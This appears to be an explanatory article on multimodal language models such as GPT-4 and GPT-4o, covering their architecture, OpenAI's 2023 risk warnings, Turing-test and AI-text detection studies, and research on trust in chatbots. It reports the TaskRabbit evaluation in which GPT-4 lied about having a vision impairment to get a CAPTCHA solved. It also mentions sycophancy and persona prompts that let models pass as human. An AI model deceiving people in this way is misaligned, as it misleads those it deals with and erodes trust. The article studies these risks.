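# Multimodal language models such as GPT-4 and the social risks of human-like text

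## What a large multimodal model is and how it differs from earlier language models

A large multimodal model is a language model that takes in, and sometimes produces, pictures or sound as well as text. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, made such models widely known. Its successors write letters, answer questions about photographs, draw, and hold spoken conversations at roughly human pace. Readers often cannot tell their prose from a person's. Most of the social worries about these models stem from this similarity, because software that writes like a person may also be able to persuade or mislead like one, in millions of conversations at once.

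The GPT models before GPT-4 handled only text. The internal change is smaller than it looks from outside. GPT-4 still predicts the next item in a sequence, as GPT-2 did in 2019. The main differences are that the sequence can now include more than text, and that further training turns the text predictor into an assistant.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, or (in a multimodal model) a piece of an image or sound turned into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris", a little on "a" or "the", and practically none on "banana". To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A page of prose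 takes several hundred rounds. Engineers call a model that works this way *autoregressive*.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, until its probabilities fit a very large body of existing text. A quantity called the loss measures how bad the fit is. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, the paper that introduced a model of that name from the British laboratory DeepMind, used a form of the loss that covers pictures too. For a text of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ with images $x$ placed among them, it is

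$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{\leq \ell}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y_{<\ell}$ for the tokens before position $\ell$, and $x_{\leq \ell}$ for the images that come before it. Take the images away and this is the loss of an ordinary text model. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

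For example, if the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.105 to the loss (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 adds 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.605. Because the loss is much larger when the model gives the actual token a very low probability, training pushes the model towards probabilities that match how often people wrote each continuation.

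The formula doesn't measure truth, so predicting a false sentence that people often write lowers the loss just as predicting a true one does. Facts do help with prediction, since a model that has learned some chemistry is better at guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook. Rhetoric helps too, because the training text includes speeches, advertisements, sales letters and messages of condolence. A model that predicts these well has learned their patterns, whether or not anyone intended it to.

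The loss also falls predictably as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this with the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is the amount of computation and $c$ is the loss that remains however much computation is used. The curve was fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Particular abilities were harder to predict. OpenAI's researchers registered forecasts of how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, and most were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. On another task, where earlier models had become worse as they grew, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Developers can therefore know roughly how well their next model will predict text without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

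### Post-training

After this first stage of text prediction, called pre-training, a model does little except continue text. If it is given a question, it may well respond with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how the model answers.

Fine-tuning commonly begins with example conversations. Developers collect or generate questions with good answers and train the model on them, using the same loss as in pretraining but computing it only on the answers. This makes the model better at producing the assistant's half of a conversation and at stopping when the answer is complete.

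The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form, the model generates several answers to one prompt and human raters choose the best. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-4 but did not publish its method.

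RLHF shifts the target of training from text that resembles what people have written, which pre-training favours, to text that raters like. Both targets usually favour accurate text, and raters tend to dislike obvious errors, but a rater who cannot check a claim may still reward an answer for sounding confident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model in March 2023, mentions a side effect known as sycophancy, in which models tend to repeat back the answer a user seems to prefer.

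Post-training changed GPT-4's behavior more than its exam performance. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF and found that the two versions did equally well on average, so the ability to answer them came from pre-training. To see how behavior changed, OpenAI compared the released model with an early version that had learned to follow instructions but had few safety measures. Testers asked both for a Facebook comment that would persuade someone to join Al-Qaeda. The early version wrote three, and the released version declined. Later training had changed the response, but the model could already write such comments before then, which is one reason why people who find a way around a model's refusals can get so much out of it.

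### From GPT-2 to GPT-4o and after

OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018. GPT-2, released in 2019, was larger and could write coherent prose at some length. GPT-3, in 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and introduced *few-shot learning*. A user could put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three English sentences with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. In late 2022, OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, giving the general public a text model that could follow instructions in plain language and hold a conversation.

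GPT-4 accepted both images and text but returned only text. It also handled text much better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated American bar exam, and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 86.4 per cent. OpenAI also showed raters pairs of answers to 5,214 prompts without saying which model wrote which, and the raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 per cent of them.

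Image input contributed little to these gains. OpenAI ran the same exams on a version of GPT-4 without image input, and the bar exam score was identical, 298 out of 400. Image input raised the score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination from 157 to 163 out of 170. On one mathematics competition, the score was lower with image input (30 points) than without it (36), though this may be noise. In 2023, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 mostly in its better text prediction and post-training, so most of the early research on its social effects dealt with its writing.

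In the same report OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Outside researchers could study GPT-4's behaviour but could not connect it to how OpenAI had built the model. Research on other companies' closed models has faced much the same limit.

From September 2023, ChatGPT subscribers could upload images and talk to the chatbot, though separate programs converted their speech to text and the replies back to speech. GPT-4o ("o" for "omni"), which OpenAI released in May 2024, did not need those programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a single neural network takes in any combination of text, audio, images and video, and generates any combination of text, audio and images. It responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at the fastest, which is close to the gap people leave between turns in conversation.

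None of these models is current. OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT at the end of April 2025 but kept GPT-4 available to software developers for longer. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public schedule of retirements, lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the original March 2023 version. The last versions of GPT-4 shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the change (OpenAI, 2026). It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before but restored it after some paying users objected. The last two GPT-4o text versions open to developers are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's schedule of November 2026. Many of the best-known experiments on persuasion and misinformation used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and researchers who want to repeat one on GPT-4 can no longer get the model through OpenAI's standard service.

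In December 2026 the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 close behind. OpenAI also sells specialised models for pictures and speech. In November 2026 it released two image generators, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare, and enabled all organisations that use its GPT-Live voice model to place telephone calls with it.

### How a picture enters the model

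A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes with these vectors. To handle pictures, a model must also turn them into vectors that the same network can use. OpenAI has not published how GPT-4 does this, but several openly documented models show ways it can be done.

**Cutting into patches.** A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the grid into square patches and treated each patch as if it were a word. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, with $C$ colour channels and patches of side $P$, gives

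$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} \text{ patches of } P^2 \cdot C \text{ numbers each.}$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels can be split into square patches 14 pixels wide. Sixteen patches fit along each side, so there are $N = 16 \times 16 = 256$ patches, and each holds $14 \times 14 \times 3 = 588$ numbers. Together they hold 150,528 numbers, as many as the original image, so this step rearranges the image without losing any information.

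These networks use patches instead of single pixels to reduce computation. They are *transformers*, in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other through an operation called attention, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. The 50,176 pixels in the example would form about 2.5 billion pairs, compared with 65,536 for the 256 patches.

The encoder's first layer converts the 588 numbers of each patch into a vector of fixed width, which is 1,024 numbers in the "Large" version of the network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built. The encoder then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position, since otherwise the network could not distinguish the top left corner from the bottom right. The resulting vectors pass through 24 layers of attention. The output is still 256 vectors, but each now describes its patch in the context of the whole image. A patch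 of brown fur, for example, gets a different vector if the rest of the image shows a dog than if it shows a coat.

Developers often train such an encoder on images paired with captions. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known example, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Alayrac and colleagues pointed out that such a model only scores how well a text matches an image, so it can pick the right caption from a list but cannot write one. Writing a caption requires connecting the encoder to a model that generates language.

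**Projection.** The vectors from the image encoder do not fit the language model, which has its own internal space and usually a different width. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, solved this about as simply as one could. Their model, LLaVA, multiplies the encoder's output $\mathbf{Z}_v$ by a single trainable matrix $\mathbf{W}$:

$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{Z}_v$$

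The result $\mathbf{H}_v$ is a series of vectors as wide as the word vectors. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for such models, reports that in one common size this network takes in 1,024 numbers for each patch and outputs 4,096. LLaVA-1.5 also works with larger images, 336 pixels on a side, which are divided into 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side.

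Once projected, an image patch is a token in the sense that the language model can process it in sequence. It lies in the same space as the words but does not match any entry in the vocabulary, so the model cannot output it.

LLaVA places the projected patches in the same sequence as the words of the user's question. The language model then processes patches and words in the same way. When it processes the word "unusual" in a question, it can use information from a patch of the photograph just as it uses information from the preceding word.

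Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 images with captions and adjusted only the matrix $\mathbf{W}$, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged. In the second, they adjusted the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images, with answers. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and lists of object coordinates, without receiving the images. The researchers instructed it to write as though the assistant were looking at the picture, and LLaVA learned its style of describing pictures from these examples.

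With this method, LLaVA scored 85.1 per cent of GPT-4's mark on a test the team had devised, but it also made fluent mistakes. The team gave it a photograph of a man ironing clothes on a vehicle in city traffic. LLaVA's answer placed him on the back of a minivan in one conversation, and on top of a yellow SUV, holding a portable ladder, in another. The two descriptions cannot both be right, but both are detailed and assured, so a reader without the photograph could not tell from the style of either that it might be wrong.

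Flamingo, the DeepMind model, took another route and kept the picture out of the text sequence. Its image encoder (an older type of network that does not use patches) produces a grid of vectors, and a further component condenses the grid, whatever its size, into exactly 64 visual tokens. Alayrac and colleagues then inserted new layers between the existing layers of a finished language model. In each new layer the text sends out queries and the visual tokens supply what comes back, an operation called *cross-attention*. If $y$ is the text's internal state and $x$ the visual tokens, the cross-attention step computes

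$$y + \tanh(\alpha) \cdot \text{CrossAttention}(y, x)$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how much the new layer contributes. It starts at zero, and since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the layer contributes nothing at first and the model behaves exactly like the original text model. Training then increases the layer's contribution as far as the pictures help predict the text. The original language layers stay fixed throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats Flamingo as the template for all models that add trained vision components to a fixed language model.

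Flamingo's training data came entirely from the web and included about 43 million pages with text and pictures in their original order, and more than two billion images with captions. GPT-3 had been notable for learning text tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and Flamingo could do the same with pictures. With 32 examples and no further training, the largest version beat the best specialised systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks for images and video.

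Cross-attention keeps a long document with many images from filling up with visual tokens, and it leaves the original language model intact. A single sequence is simpler to build and lets words and image patches interact at every layer, but each image adds several hundred tokens.

A third design uses one vocabulary for text and images instead of joining two finished networks. A separate network, the tokenizer, matches each piece of an image to the closest entry in a limited codebook and keeps that entry's number. These numbered codes join the vocabulary as if they were new words. Chameleon, a model from Meta, works this way. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of such designs, reports that Chameleon crops each picture to 512 by 512 pixels and represents it with 1,024 tokens, drawn from 8,192 image codes. *Emu3* (2024) extends the idea to video, with one transformer trained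 from scratch on text, images and video.

The loss from the start of this account applies here unchanged, except that $y$ now includes pieces of pictures. The drawback is that turning an image into codes discards information. One choice among 8,192 codes carries 13 bits, so the 1,024 codes for an image carry 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, while the raw pixel values of the cropped image take up 786 kilobytes. Much of the difference is redundancy, but some of it is detail, and small print is likely to be lost. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, identifies the tokenizer as the bottleneck of this design for the same reason, since the transformer never receives what the tokenizer discards.

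### How models produce pictures and speech

The kinds of output a model can produce depend on what it was trained to predict. Flamingo and LLaVA were trained to predict only text, so they return only text. A model with image codes in its vocabulary can generate images the same way it generates text, by predicting one code after another. An image in Chameleon's format takes over a thousand codes. Once the sequence is complete, a decoder converts it into pixels.

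The main alternative is *diffusion*, in which a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a description, until an image is left. For a time ChatGPT made pictures by writing a description and passing it to a separate image generator, DALL-E 3. Many designs now combine the two methods. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes one system, Vega, that predicts tokens for the content of a video's key frames and uses a diffusion model to produce their appearance. Emu3 doesn't use diffusion, while other models use a form of it even for text.

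Multimodal models handle speech much as they handle pictures. A tokenizer divides the sound into very short stretches and assigns codes to each, the model predicts further codes, and a decoder turns them into a waveform. The set of possible codes can be small. AnyGPT, one of the open models in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, adds 1,024 codes for speech and 8,192 for music.

Older voice assistants chained three programs together: one transcribed the user's words, a language model composed a reply, and a synthesiser read it out. The transcript left out tone of voice, hesitation and laughter. A single network that works on the sound itself can respond to these and produce them, but it can also go wrong in new ways. During tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI observed rare cases in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. This is not so strange, since the model continues sequences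 and the user's voice is part of the sequence. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a second program that cuts off the output if the voice departs from them. Experiments can test how audiences respond to synthetic voices and images, as distinct from text.

### What OpenAI warned of in 2023

Discussions of the risks use several terms that people often use loosely in everyday speech. *Persuasion* is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. It can be honest, as when a doctor convinces a patient to get vaccinated by explaining the evidence. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning, for example through deception, pressure or false urgency. *Deception* means leading someone to believe something false in order to bring about some further result. *Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whether or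 not anyone intends to deceive, and *disinformation* is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. In 2023, OpenAI used "misinformation" more narrowly, only for content that was not intended to deceive. The wider sense suits language models better, because a model may produce the same false paragraph by mistake or at a propagandist's request, and a reader cannot tell which.

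OpenAI wrote that people seeking to influence others could use GPT-4 to produce realistic and targeted news articles, tweets, dialogue and emails. Earlier research had found that GPT-3's appeals on political issues were nearly as effective as those written by people, and OpenAI expected GPT-4 to do better. Results from outside testers suggested that the model could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. It could also draft plausible plans, such as how to set two factions of a group against each other, and tailor a message to a person when given information about them. OpenAI thought GPT-4 would be less useful to propagandists who need reliable facts, because it can make facts up.

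The other large concern was *hallucination*, the usual term for output that is nonsensical or untruthful. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding hallucination on general questions, and 29 points higher on tasks where the model had to stick to a given text. OpenAI argued that the remaining errors may do more harm as models become more truthful, because people check a source less once it has been right about things they know. The company called this excessive trust *overreliance*. Based on early studies, it added that a model's hedging may also increase overreliance, because users come to trust an assistant that sounds careful.

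OpenAI also raised the broader possibility that a flood of false text could make people doubt true information. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had called one consequence the "liar's dividend," in which someone caught by genuine evidence can dismiss it as fabricated because anything might be fake.

The document's most famous passage describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that examined GPT-4 before its release. The center had the model hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs). The worker asked, half in jest, whether he was dealing with a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model generated a note that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. By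 the definitions above, this is deception, and also manipulation, since the false excuse got the worker to act. It is less clear how much the exchange shows about GPT-4's tendencies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that people gave the model much more direction than the published account suggests. The same testers also found GPT-4 ineffective at the larger task they were examining, copying itself and acquiring resources without human help.

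These warnings were forecasts informed by more than 50 experts who had probed the model. Many of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked the published examples to illustrate particular dangers. The tests showed that GPT-4 could write propaganda on request, but they did not measure whether it would change readers' minds. The document also left image input out of its scope, so the main public account of the multimodal model's risks on the day of its release dealt almost entirely with text.

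## Why the text reads as human, and whether people can tell

Most of OpenAI's 2023 warnings rested on how closely GPT-4's writing resembled a person's. That resemblance can matter in three ways, and writers often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. A model *passes as human* when someone thinks a person wrote its words. People may also *treat it as human*, thanking it or confiding in it, while knowing it is software. And they may *believe* what it says, whatever they think it is. One of these can happen without another. People believe a pocket calculator, for example, without mistaking it for a person, and they may think a person wrote a scam email but still not believe it.

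### Where the likeness comes from

The text reads as human mostly because of pre-training. The training text includes teenagers' forum posts as well as encyclopaedias, so the model learns to predict slang, typing errors, evasions and jokes. *Statistics is not measurement*, a paper on method in psychology, argues that the resulting fluency triggers an old human tendency to attribute human traits to things that do not have them. It takes very little fluency to trigger this tendency. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed a short list of hand-written rules, led some users to credit it with human qualities, and researchers still call this the *ELIZA effect*.

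Post-training then favours fluent and friendly answers, since raters tend to like them. These answers are pleasant to read but may seem less human, since few people reply to every message promptly and in tidy paragraphs. The polished style also has characteristic words that some readers have learned to recognise.

Telling the model to play a particular person removes much of that polish. Whoever sets up the model can do this with a few paragraphs of ordinary English in the prompt. In the best experiments on the subject, this instruction made more difference than the choice of model.

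### Conversations with a hidden partner

Alan Turing proposed the standard test in 1950. An interrogator types messages to two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. Many researchers have run a simpler version with a single witness. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model and guessed which it was. They were right in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of the games against a model.

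Results from tests with a single witness are hard to interpret, because a player who calls everyone human will let every machine pass. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) returned to Turing's arrangement. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator held typed conversations with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The machine's *win rate* is the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose it, so guessing would give it 50 per cent. A win rate reliably below that means interrogators could tell the difference at least some of the time.

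The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. All the language models were instructed to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given background such as recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed each reply according to the length of the messages.

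Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 people from Prolific and a fixed 15 minutes per game. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model by then.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
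| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups that played five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study for general readers, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so.

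Jones and Bergen argue that a model can need a script and still pass, because every AI system needs some instruction, and a language model without any would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. The objection that a scripted model has not really passed matters even less for the social risks, because a fraudster can write a convincing persona once and reuse it.

A more serious statistical worry is that "passing" here means that interrogators did not do reliably better than chance, which can also happen if they are inattentive or the sample is small. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were paying some attention. Still, LLaMa's 45 per cent among the students rests on 108 games, too few to tell whether its true rate was 40 or 50 per cent. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups. Interrogators judged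 it to be the human more often than they did the real person they were talking to at the same time. GPT-5's 59 per cent was only marginally above chance.

According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. Even ELIZA won some games this way, because interrogators did not expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. The human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old.

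The interrogators' methods fit this account. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model has plenty to imitate. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. Few did either, however, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Verdicts were also more accurate when the interrogator had noticed that a witness didn't know something.

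The students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. If shared background helps, it should be harder for a model to pass in a small language community. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested this in Finland, expecting the model to struggle. Over 36 games, the judges gave 17 correct final verdicts and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided, and the model met the study's preset criterion for passing. With so few games, the Finnish judges' true ability could lie anywhere from clearly worse than guessing to being right about twice as often as wrong. The study is therefore decent evidence that Finnish does not make a model easy to catch, but weak evidence that judges cannot tell a model from a person.

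### GPT-4 and the hired worker

GPT-4's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker is the most famous case of a model passing as a person outside a psychology experiment. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, later published a log, *The TaskRabbit example*, that largely supports Melanie Mitchell's criticism that people had guided the model more than the reports suggested.

The idea of hiring someone came from the opening prompt, not from GPT-4. The prompt stated that GPT-4 could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images or sound, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves such puzzles for a fee. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and the false name Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and was forgiving when they were ambiguous. When GPT-4 encountered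 another CAPTCHA at the login page, it proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that line with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

GPT-4 wrote the lie itself, however, and no human edited either its note about making up an excuse or the excuse. The excuse is less inventive than it first seems, because the prompt had already said that the model could not process images, which in a person would roughly be a vision impairment.

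The lie also achieved less than most retellings imply. *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, an early press report by Cox, repeats the original description's ending, in which the human "then provides the results". The worker did provide them, but he had already opened the account and solved an earlier CAPTCHA before he asked the question, so he may well have solved the next one without the lie. By the time GPT-4 submitted his answer, the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test. In later evaluations, the center's staff stopped helping models that got stuck and intervened only to get past refusals.

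A model from early 2023, given a false name and a goal, produced a plausible lie when someone asked it a direct question. In their persona instructions, Jones and Bergen asked models to do something similar, and the later models did it for 15 minutes at a time.

### Sorting human texts from generated ones

Someone reading a finished text can't test its author with nonsense input and must judge from the text alone. Readers already found this difficult before ChatGPT. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* describes an early comparison in which people classified stories, news articles and recipes as human or machine-written. Their accuracy was 58 per cent when GPT-2 had written the machine versions and 50 per cent when GPT-3 had.

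In six experiments reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people a total of 7,600 short self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Some came from real websites, and language models of the time had generated the others. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified the source 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 51.6 per cent when participants were paid for correct answers and 51.2 per cent when they were told after each answer whether they had been right.

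The participants did, however, agree with each other more often than chance would predict, so they must have shared some rules of thumb, and those rules were mostly bad. They took the first person and talk of family as signs of a human author, although both were equally common in generated texts. They took bad grammar as a sign of a machine, although people had made more of the mistakes. A few cues were sound, such as nonsensical or repetitive content. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group label the texts for these two faults without asking who wrote them, and a simple rule based on the labels identified the author 58.8 per cent of the time. The texts therefore contained usable evidence, but misleading cues outweighed it in readers' judgements.

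Predictable mistakes can also be exploited. The researchers trained software to predict which texts people would judge human, then used it to select generated self-descriptions likely to pass. New participants judged these human 65.7 per cent of the time, against 51.7 per cent for descriptions that humans had written. Jones and Bergen later found the same reversal in conversation. The researchers achieved this result through a better understanding of what readers look for, without needing a better language model.

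Those results date from before most people had used a chatbot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that practice can help a great deal. They took articles from American newspapers and magazines, had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle, and hired freelancers to tell which was which. Four freelancers who seldom or never used language models for writing labelled 57 per cent of the generated articles as generated, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones. Their accuracy was roughly 52 per cent, almost exactly what Jakesch and colleagues had measured. The four rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

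Five others, who used models heavily for writing and editing, caught 93 per cent of the generated articles in the same test and rarely mistook a human's article for a model's. Across 300 articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, the five's majority vote was wrong once. They pointed to words that models favour, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where a model varies the verb. The less experienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone and, like the participants of 2022, believed that correct grammar points to a human.

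The five readers show that some heavy users can spot AI text, but they don't show much about how common this skill is, because the researchers found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Individual skill could also fail when the model or prompt changed. One of the five, who relied on informality as a sign of human writing, detected 87 per cent of GPT-4o's articles but only 17 per cent of o1-pro's, and none when the researchers prompted o1-pro to write in a more human manner. All three models in the study date from 2024.

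Jones and Bergen's data seem to conflict with this, because their interrogators' accuracy did not depend on how often they used chatbots or how much they knew about language models. The tasks differ enough to explain the conflict. A magazine article gives a reader hundreds of words in the model's default style, while Jones and Bergen's messages were limited to 300 characters and the persona replaced that style with slang. Chatting with a model also gives people different practice from editing its prose for a living.

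Other recent results vary. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of generated academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones. In another test it lists, faculty and fellows in spine surgery could not tell who had written applicants' personal statements. By contrast, readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* attributed 83 per cent of answers correctly. They recognised nearly all of the specialists' answers but took 30 per cent of the chatbots' for human. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters mostly could not tell a model's choices in simple economic games from a person's, but generally beat chance once they also read the written reasons for the choices. So unaided readers do a little better than chance on average,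 and much better when the model and the people it is compared with both write in their usual style.

People struggle to recognise AI text more because of how they judge it than because of the text itself. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* notes that statistical analysis of style has separated human from generated text almost perfectly in both English and Japanese, while most people rely on intuition. The leading models now recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Most people have probably never taken a proper test of this skill, according to *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, so they seldom learn that their intuition is poor and remain overconfident.

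### Trusting what one knows to be a machine

Most people who talk to ChatGPT know it is a chatbot because they chose to open one, but its human manner may still affect them. Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style leads people to trust false health information from what they know is a chatbot (*Chat but Verify*, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026).

The researchers told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one sample question to send, and the assistant replied with false information. In one reply, it said that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) quotes Liao as calling this reply ridiculous. Participants then rated how credible they found the assistant.

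The experiment varied two things. The assistant's manner was either low or high in conversational cues. Participants also had one of four arrangements for checking the answer:

- no means of verification;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a verification button that they had to click before they could continue;
- the same kind of button, which they could click or ignore.

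This makes eight combinations, with about 60 people in each if the groups were equal. Liao and Sundar had registered the design beforehand.

Participants who used the more conversational assistant trusted it more, even though it gave them false information. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and do not pick up on emotion. The conversational manner made participants less likely to apply this assumption, which increased their trust. They still knew the assistant was an AI, so the effect did not depend on deceiving them about that.

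The warning icon by itself did not lower trust, but participants who clicked a verification button found the false information less credible. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. Some of the benefit may reflect who clicks, since people who already have doubts are more likely to check. The compulsory button is the better test because everyone who saw it had to click, whether or not they had doubts.

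The experiment has two limitations. Each participant asked only one question, so it did not test a full conversation. Every answer was also false, so the experiment cannot show whether a friendly manner makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or simply raises their trust in everything the assistant writes. The second would be less alarming, but people would still trust false answers more.

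Yazan (2026) comes closer to ordinary use because participants could consult both chatbots and web search. They still relied on the chatbot's answers. A warm style made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, which fits Liao and Sundar's result. Whether people checked depended mainly on how much they trusted chatbots beforehand, and very little on the answer itself. An optional button therefore looks like a weak safeguard, because the people who most need it are the least likely to press it. Participants who checked with further AI sources were more accurate, but those who checked with traditional web search were not.

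A chatbot also doesn't need a warm manner for people to take it seriously. Landrum (2026) found that people generally regard health advice from AI as competent, though they give licensed clinicians more credit. People sceptical of medical authority may rate the AI's advice more favourably than others do.

A model does not seem to need to pass as human to change someone's mind. In *A moral Turing test*, readers recognised a model's moral judgments more often than chance, even after the researchers had edited them to seem more human. The paper suggests that people may deny that an AI can be a moral agent and still find its judgments persuasive, especially in hard cases. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which talking to a model weakened their belief in conspiracy theories and other inaccurate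 claims, whether they thought they were talking to a person or a machine.

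## How persuasion and manipulation are measured

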